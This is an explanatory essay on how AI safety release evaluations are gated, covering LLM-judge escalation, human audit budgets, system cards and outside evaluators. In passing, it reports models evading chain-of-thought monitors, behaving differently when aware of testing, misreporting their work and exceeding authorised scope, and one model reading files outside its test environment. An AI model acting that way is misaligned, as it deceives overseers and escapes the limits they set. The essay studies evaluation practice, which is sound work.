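One test used English texts on which GPT-4o-mini had made 150 errors. The best simple confidence measure escalated 331 items, at a reported cost of $132. The trained model escalated 148, at a cost of $38. The published accuracy scores imply that the 331 items included 117 of the errors and the 148 included 105, so with the trained model reviewers would have found nearly as many errors with less than half the work.

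The dollar figures are misleading, however. The formula charges for every review and every remaining error, then subtracts the loss that each caught error would have caused. At about 54 cents each, the 148 reviews alone would cost $80. Without the subtraction, the total is about $127 for trusting every verdict, $118 for escalating with the trained model (about 7% less), and $207 for escalating with the simple measure.

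Results were weaker on a second dataset, of short videos in 12 languages, where some judges gained nothing. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the trained model cut escalations from 90 to 20, which the paper presents as a saving. But the scores imply that those 20 included only 8 of the 45 errors, compared with 30 among the original 90. Letting errors through is reasonable if each costs only about as much as one and a half reviews, but most safety failures cost more. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that their model uses fixed costs, while real costs vary with severity and the reviewer's expertise.

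### Thresholds with a guarantee

A team that can't quantify how bad errors are can set a tolerated error rate instead. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to choose a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts within that limit. For example, a team might tolerate disagreement with people on 10% of accepted verdicts and want at most a 10% chance of exceeding that rate.

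1. People label a calibration sample, which had 500 items in the main experiments. The judge labels the same items and gives a confidence for each.
2. The team starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the verdicts above it disagree with the human labels.
3. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate. If 12 of 200 verdicts disagree, the observed rate is 6% and the 90% upper bound is 8.8%, so the threshold passes.
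4. It lowers the threshold in small steps until the bound goes over the limit, and keeps the last threshold that passed. If the next step gave 20 disagreements in 250, the observed rate would be only 8%, but the bound would be 10.7% and the threshold would fail.
5. Verdicts above the threshold stand, and the other items go to a stronger judge. The team sets that judge's threshold in the same way, using only the calibration items on which the first judge was unsure. With two judges, each gets half of the allowed 10% chance of failure.
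6. Items on which no judge is confident get no automated label. In a release evaluation, they would go to people.

The team can test many thresholds without weakening the guarantee because it tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure.

The guarantee holds even if the judge's confidence is a poor guide to its errors, but then few verdicts will pass. Jung and colleagues improved the confidence estimates by showing the judge examples labelled by several people and averaging its predictions of how each person would label the new item. On one dataset, this cut the average gap between GPT-4 Turbo's confidence and its accuracy from 22 to 10 percentage points.

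In a test on summaries with a 90% agreement target, three judges of increasing strength labelled 56% of the items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. When GPT-4 Turbo labelled every item, it never met the target. On chatbot responses with an 85% target, the judges labelled 63% of the items and met the target in 91% of runs. GPT-4 Turbo, the most expensive of the three, supplied only 17.5% of those labels.

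Having people review the items that judges leave unlabelled can be expensive. The judges left 44% of the summaries to people. At that rate, people would have to review 4,400 of every 10,000 outputs, which would cost about $13,000 at $3 per review.

Guaranteed agreement with people is also the wrong goal for safety, because when harm is rare, a judge that passes every output agrees with people on nearly all of them. A safety team should apply the procedure only to outputs the judge confidently calls "safe" and limit the share of those that are harmful. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 1%, the team needs at least 299 such outputs in the calibration sample, none of them harmful.

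The guarantee assumes that the calibration items and the new items come from the same distribution. A new model or a new type of attack breaks that assumption. Jung and colleagues tested one such shift, calibrating on some chatbots' responses and testing on others', and still met every target in more than 90% of runs. This result is encouraging for a change of model, but the responses came from ordinary chats, so it provides little evidence about outputs from attacks, on which *A Coin Flip for Safety* found judges close to chance.

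When a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, a web search may settle the item without human review. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), an unsure judge searches the web and tries again, and only items that remain uncertain would go to human review. The method was tested only on factual questions, where the error rate stayed at or below the chosen limit in every configuration. With a 20% limit, the method raised the share of one question set that an 8-billion-parameter judge could label from 7% to 82%. With a 5% limit, no judge could label more than 21% of any set. When the researchers repeated the searches three months later, many of the pages had changed, but the error rate stayed below the limit.

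In a safety review, a search might show that an unfamiliar compound is dangerous. But the judge searches only when it is unsure, so it never looks up the compound if it confidently passes the answer.

Li and colleagues had Jev pick the better response in each pair and escalated its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. With a threshold fixed in advance, they escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs. The two judges together were right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets, the combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, but the researchers had to escalate 74% of pairs. Jev's confidence was a less reliable indicator of whether its verdict was correct when the worse response was more elaborately written.

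Their advice on setting thresholds applies to human review too. With about 100 labels from the task, choosing the threshold by its average result carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Requiring a lower confidence bound to meet that two-point limit cut the risk to about 5%.

### Errors that escalation never reaches

Escalation sends a judge's errors to human reviewers only if the judge is unsure or the judges disagree. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgments, mostly about the quality of essays, answers and conversations. On Jev's most confident errors, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Escalating disagreements between Jev and one of these judges would have sent reviewers only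 about one in 25 of those errors.

Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to another judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Some of the "errors" that judges share may reflect scoring habits that the human raters never wrote down. How much the judges' errors overlap also varies. On a set of difficult questions, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra repeated only 15 of Jev's 75 errors.

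Suppose the three judges with a shared blind spot, from the section on correlated errors, label 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. Each judge misses 20% of the harmful outputs, and half of those misses are the same for all three. Each also raises false alarms on 1.4% of the safe outputs, independently of the other two.

| Verdicts | Outputs | Harmful outputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| All three flag | 63 | 63 |
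| The judges disagree | 437 | 27 |
| All three pass | 9,500 | 10 |

Reviewers see 27 harmful outputs if they read only the outputs the judges disagree on, and 90 if they also read the unanimous flags. The other ten harmful outputs are not among the 500 flagged, so reading those 500 more carefully would not find them.

A random audit sample can include harmful outputs that every judge passed. Since people already read every output that any judge flagged, the team can draw the whole audit from the other 9,500. An audit of 300 would probably contain none of the ten harmful outputs that the judges passed, but it can rule out a much larger number of misses. If the judges had passed 300 harmful outputs instead of ten, the audit would contain nine or ten of them on average and would almost always contain at least one.

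| Audited outputs, none harmful | Cost at $3 each | Harmful outputs that could remain among the 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $300 | about 280 |
| 300 | $900 | about 95 |
| 900 | $2,700 | about 30 |
| 3,000 | $9,000 | about 8 |

(The last column gives 95% upper bounds, calculated as in the previous section.)

The size of the audit should depend on how large a blind spot the team needs to rule out. The team should set aside the audit's share of the budget first, because a run with many false alarms could otherwise leave nothing for it. The rest should go to reviewing flagged outputs, starting with the most severe hazards. If the budget won't cover every flag, the team should reserve enough to review a random sample of the remaining flags, so that it can still estimate how many of them are real.

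An audit spread evenly over many hazards may include too few outputs per hazard to be useful. With 300 outputs and 12 hazards, each hazard gets 25, and finding no harm among 25 shows only that the rate is below about 11%. A better audit concentrates on the hazards where a miss would matter most.

If the audit finds a harmful output, it adds about 32 to the estimated total, because the team read one in 32 of the outputs that the judges had passed. In the example, the estimate would rise from 90 to about 122. The team should also find out why all three judges missed the output and search the other passed outputs for similar cases. Cases found in that search don't belong in the estimate, because they are not a random sample.

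### An illustrative budget for 10,000 outputs

Suppose a judge call costs $0.01 and a human review costs $3. These prices are illustrative, but the first is close to the price of a GPT-6 Astra call, and the second is between the crowd-work and RAND rates.

| Arrangement | Judge calls | Human reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10,000 | 0 | $100 |
| Three judges | 30,000 | 0 | $300 |
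| Three judges, 500 escalated and 300 audited outputs | 30,000 | 800 | $2,700 |
| People alone | 0 | 10,000 | $30,000 |

In the mixed arrangement, human reviews account for $2,400 of the $2,700. Adding two judges would cost $200, but they would also raise false alarms, and having people read another 200 flagged outputs would cost $600.

Having people read everything costs $27,300 more than the mixed arrangement. If it lowers the chance of a wrong release by one percentage point, it pays for itself when a wrong release costs more than

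$27,300 / 0.01 = $2.73 million.

If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, a wrong release would have to cost more than $27.3 million.

How much full review lowers the chance of a wrong decision depends on how close the result is to the limit. In the example, reviewers confirm that 90 of the flagged outputs are harmful. If they find no harmful outputs in the audit, the total is between 90 and about 185, or 0.9% to 1.85% of outputs. The model would then pass a 3% limit and fail a 0.5% limit regardless of what further review found. Further review could change the decision only if the limit were inside that range, such as 1.5%.

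Even then, the team has cheaper options than reading everything. Auditing another 600 outputs would cost $1,800. If none of those were harmful either, the model would pass, because the upper bound would fall to between 1.2% and 1.3%, depending on how the team allows for the second attempt.

The $3 pays for one person to read one output. If two people read each output and a third settles disagreements, full review would cost about $67,000 and the mixed arrangement about $5,650, assuming the readers disagree at the rate in the HealthBench estimate. The break-even cost of a wrong release would rise to about $6.1 million.

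### What more review costs, apart from fees

**Delay.** The non-experts in Dev and colleagues' pilot took five to six minutes per item. At five minutes each, 10,000 outputs would take 833 hours, or 14 working days for ten people each reading six hours a day. The 800 outputs in the mixed arrangement would take the same people just over a day. If each day of delay cost the company $10,000, full review would cost about $157,000 more than the mixed arrangement, and the break-even cost of a wrong release would be nearly $16 million. Delay can also harm users if the new version is safer than their current one.

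Human review may become the slowest part of an evaluation as other parts speed up. Anthropic (2026) compared an automated system for finding attacks on the classifiers that protect its models against biological misuse with bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such attacks. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. The study did not test the labelling of outputs, but finding attacks faster will leave reviewers with more outputs to read.

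More labels can also save money by making the gate less likely to block a model that meets the limit. With the exact gate for a 1% limit, described in the previous section, a model whose true rate is 0.5% passes 22% of the time if people label 299 outputs, and 92% of the time if they label 3,000. The extra labels cost about $8,100, so for a model that good, they save money on average if a wrong block costs more than about $11,600. Preventing wrong blocks may be the main reason to buy more labels, because the gate limits wrong releases whatever the sample size.

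**Reviewers' exposure to disturbing material.** Escalation hardly reduces the number of harmful texts that people read, because the judges send most of those texts to reviewers. In the example, full review would expose reviewers to 100 harmful outputs among 10,000, and the mixed arrangement to about 90 among 800. Reviewers would read less overall, but about one output in nine would be harmful, compared with one in 100 under full review. A company can limit the time each person spends on such material, let people decline certain subjects and offer them support. It can also have people read only a sample of the outputs that the judges flag unanimously, since nearly all of those flags are correct in the example. A sample isn't enough for hazards where a single confirmed case stops a release, but reviewers checking for those hazards can stop once they have confirmed one case.

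Few people can tell whether instructions for making a pathogen would work, and a company may not be able to hire more of them before a release at any price. If a specialist review costs $25, the 800 reviews in the mixed arrangement would cost $20,000, and reviewing every output would cost $250,000. Cheaper reviewers can't replace specialists, because in the RAND pilot, people with at most an introductory biology background did no better than GPT-4.1 on biology questions. Specialists should read the flagged and audited outputs on dangerous subjects, and trained non-specialists should handle hazards such as scams and harassment.

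### Harms without a price

All these calculations require an estimate of the cost of a wrong release. A company can reasonably estimate the cost of refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, but it has no comparable way to estimate the harm from a model that helps someone make a nerve agent. Both the probability and the number of deaths could be wrong by a factor of 100, so the expected loss could be wrong by a factor of 10,000, and the break-even calculation could justify almost any budget.

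Company accounts can also leave out the people who are harmed. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of an error on lost customers and arrived at less than a dollar per error. People who are harassed or defrauded with a model's help may never have been its developer's customers, so a figure like this wouldn't include the harm to them.

One reply is that every budget implies a price for a wrong release, even if nobody states it. A company that refuses to spend $27,300 to lower the chance of a wrong release by one percentage point is acting as if a wrong release would cost less than $2.73 million. Stating that figure lets other people object to it. This is a good argument for doing the calculation, but it doesn't make the estimated cost of a catastrophe more reliable.

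For harms like these, setting a tolerated error rate is more practical than putting a price on each error. *JEV-as-a-Judge* chooses thresholds that minimise cost while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit, so nobody has to say what an error is worth. A safety team could require people to read every flagged output about chemical weapons and an audit to show that fewer than 0.1% of the passed ones are harmful. The audit would have to check about 3,000 outputs and find no harmful ones, which would cost $75,000 at $25 each. If the company can't find the money or the specialists, it hasn't met its own requirement and should hold back the release or restrict what the model can do.

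Choosing 0.1% is still a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, and it may be far too lenient for a nerve agent. However, an outside auditor can check whether a company met a published rate, but can't check a private guess about how much harm a disaster would cause.

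## What do developers and evaluators do in practice?

Developers rarely base a release decision on one failure rate. In its November 2026 guidance, Anthropic describes safety evaluations as informing whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should address. A poor result can therefore lead to an extra filter or a release to fewer users instead of a no-go.

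### Advice on judges and human checks

In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers applying to its $5 million grant programme to calibrate judges against experts' labels, report how closely the two agree and read a sample of transcripts by hand. It suggests using a judge model different from the models under test, and lists a model grading "itself or its relatives" as a common problem. It also wants tests to measure both needless refusals and harmful answers.

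Instead of a single agreement figure, applicants would do better to report sensitivity and specificity at each level of severity.

Anthropic suggests, as a rough guide for research, at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and at least 1,000 for single questions. These sample sizes are also too small for many release gates. Even if a model passed every item, the upper bounds on its failure rate would be about 3% and 0.3%, so a 100-item test could not show that a model met a 1% limit. Anthropic recommends running each item several times and averaging the scores. This reduces random variation, but three runs of 100 scenarios are not 300 independent tests, because a model that handles a scenario badly once is likely to do so again.

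Anthropic gives somewhat different advice to customers who build their own tests. It tells them to grade with ordinary software wherever the task allows, and calls human grading the most capable method. In an older guide, it favors many automatically graded questions over fewer graded by people, even if the automatic grades are slightly less accurate. That is sensible for a team checking whether its product is improving, but it's poor advice for a go/no-go decision about rare harms, where judging more outputs may barely reduce the uncertainty in the result.

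Descript, which makes video-editing software, switched from grading its agent's work by hand to grading it with language models that people periodically calibrate, according to Anthropic's guide for engineers. The MagicSchool team that Russell describes runs 21 judges on a service with millions of messages a month. The team required repeated runs to agree, chose a model separately for each judge, and softened the scoring rubrics. The number of confirmed false flags fell by 99%.

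That figure helps show whether the stricter rules discard real failures, which the team's synthetic tests left open. When 0.6% of flags were correct, 1,000 flags contained 6 real failures and 994 false alarms. Cutting the false alarms by 99% leaves about 10, and if 49% of flags are now correct, there are also about 10 real failures. On these figures, the team is finding at least as many real failures as before, if the two periods had similar numbers of messages and failures.

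Anthropic lets Claude grade itself when monitoring live use. In the self-assessments that Zhang and colleagues describe, Claude also names the type of harm, states whether it refused and gives a priority score for human review. These assessments take little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Since June 2026, they have revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Self-grading would be much harder to defend as the only check in a release evaluation.

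### The evidence in recent system cards

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and also engages crowd workers for safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

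Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did better on Anthropic's website, where each conversation includes standing safety instructions. A failure rate therefore describes a model together with its instructions and filters, and a gate has to specify the combination that users will get. The grant guidance likewise warns against using tests through a developer interface to measure risk in a consumer chatbot.

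Some of the evidence on biological risks comes from people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of trials in which participants tackled research problems with the newer Mythos 5.2 and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The last two results are estimates of how the work would have gone without the model, so they are less direct evidence than the feasibility scores.

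Other results depend on a judge. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 recognised that it was being tested and let this affect what it did. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

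The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how a model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour. The effect could be large, and a more accurate judge wouldn't correct for it. Suppose awareness suppressed all bad behaviour in the 43% of transcripts where it was present, and the model behaved in the other 57% as it does in ordinary use. An audit that found bad behaviour in 1% of transcripts would then correspond to a true rate of about 1.75%. The audit could also overstate the true rate, if the model takes more risks when it thinks nothing is real.

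OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation covering more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI presents this as one of several results in Astra's favour, but acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show.

This comparison could mislead if the monitoring missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. That is worth checking because OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Those findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra did so in the simulation. Human labels on a random sample of unflagged tasks from both models would help show whether the monitoring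 missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

Cybersecurity tests need judges less, because a program can check whether an attack worked, but OpenAI still looked beyond a single automated score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, but OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen the material in training. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and also had experts lead assessments against a hardened browser and operating system.

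### A panel that outsiders can compare

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, a public standard with five grades, tests every system with the same kinds of prompts and the same panel of judges, so nobody can choose a lenient judge for one product. However, the panel's high false-alarm rate affects even the grades that compare a system with the reference system, because false alarms raise both systems' failure rates and pull the ratio between them towards 1.

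For illustration, suppose the panel has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%, and the reference system's true failure rate is 4%.

| System | True failure rate | True ratio to reference | Measured failure rate | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4% | 1 | 6.7% | 1 |
| Safer system | 1.5% | 0.38 | 4.4% | 0.66 |
| More harmful system | 12.5% | 3.1 | 14.5% | 2.2 |

The safer system should be graded Very Good, which requires a ratio of at most 0.5, but it gets a lower grade. The more harmful one gets a better grade than it should, because it belongs in Poor, which starts at 3. MLCommons could reduce this distortion by correcting both rates for the panel's errors before calculating the ratio.

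A more basic objection is also made to general benchmarks, which is that they aren't designed around specific uses. When a group of former Google employees planned a judge that would combine people and AI, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, questioned what it would be measuring. West compared AI with medicines, which regulators assess for a particular illness, dose and type of patient. A general grade can still expose a model that fails badly on plain requests, but a company selling a mental health chatbot needs tests of that product.

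### How results become decisions

Developers publish frameworks that tie capability thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. Two of its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

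Mowshowitz describes such assessments as "a function of vibes", in which the company gathers data, sees that the numbers have risen, and decides whether the rise crosses a threshold. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but wants to know what score would have changed Anthropic's decision. In Anthropic's defence, no single score can show whether a model replaces an expert. But a company could still commit in advance to a trigger for further review, such as any report that scores above 5 out of 10 for feasibility.

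One result for Mythos 5.1 shows why such a commitment matters. In a test of how well models run influence campaigns, a variant without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models now score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them, and because the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to doubt the test, but if a high score can't count against a model, a low score is weak evidence in its favour. A team should decide what each result will mean before running a test, and follow an inconclusive result with a better test.

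Developers can also change the thresholds. New versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes. Revisions are reasonable when knowledge changes this quickly, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show what it altered. However, a threshold can only serve as a go/no-go test if it was in force before the results came in.

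Anthropic also asks Claude to review its assessments, and publishes the reviews in the risk report and the system card. This is circular by the standard of the grant guidance, since a Claude model is commenting on the safety of Claude models. Claude may raise objections that people overlooked, but its approval shouldn't count as independent support.

Developers often choose something between full release and no release. Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its own framework. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests, started with a limited set of organisations, and kept the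 strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra within days or weeks, but on 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The fullest account of the evidence comes from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to The Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor on deception and on what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It would also continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes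 used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The decision was therefore more like a comparison with the current version than a test against an absolute limit. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and the new model did worse than Astra on this. The new model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, so a gate that let capability gains offset safety losses might have passed it.

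A regression doesn't always stop a release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 even though it found the model slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. The model had improved on Mythos 5, so the result depended partly on which earlier model it was compared with. Anthropic and OpenAI use different tests, and without failure rates on a common scale, nobody can tell whether OpenAI applied a stricter standard or had a worse model.

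In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but said that the information released so far didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomed the decision, but noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what staying within scope means. Barez wanted independent oversight of such decisions and a way to find out how companies make them.

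Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem, so OpenAI would need evidence from other tests. Baronchelli said that tests of one agent can't always predict how a group of agents will behave. A judge that labels each agent's output separately could pass every output and still miss a harmful result of the agents' interaction.

This outcome was the reverse of the GPT-4o case in 2025, when OpenAI launched an update despite its testers' unease. It shows that internal testing can stop a commercially valuable model shortly before launch, but not how often equally serious concerns fail to stop one, because companies have little reason to publicise those cases.

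### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can check a company's conclusions as well as its labels. Until recently, the public could see little of their work. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, a set of safety benchmarks from Stanford University, described external safety evaluations as often opaque. The UK AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and other groups had tested large developers' models before release, but the wider research community couldn't corroborate the results.

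METR's more recent work shows how much a review depends on its terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

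A company's power to block publication makes published reviews harder to interpret, even if the company never uses it. If half of all reviews were critical and companies blocked half of those, two thirds of the published reviews would be favourable. Readers who saw only the published reviews would think better of the companies than the evaluators did. Requiring every commissioned review to be published, with redactions marked, would remove this problem.

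Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

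Anthropic argues for giving outside evaluators deep access because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help attackers, and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine that information and publish their reasoning. Outside testers have already found problems. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

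Critics doubt whether evaluators who depend on a company's cooperation can be independent of it. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. Barez worries that companies could use third-party evaluators to shape regulation for their own benefit. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wants governments, not AI companies, to lead on regulation and set enforceable limits.

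Anthropic responds with criteria for evaluators, who should be experts in advanced models and in how evaluations go wrong, and should hold no equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they don't change who picks the evaluator or who can end the arrangement. An evaluator that expects to need access to the next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one, even if it takes no money. Government rules could remove that pressure by guaranteeing access and having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

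An independent judgment can still be inaccurate. If an outside team reads only the company's report, any errors in the labels behind that report will carry over into the team's judgment. With deeper access, the team could draw its own random sample of the outputs that the company's judges passed and have its own reviewers check them. The result wouldn't depend on the company's estimate of its judges' errors.
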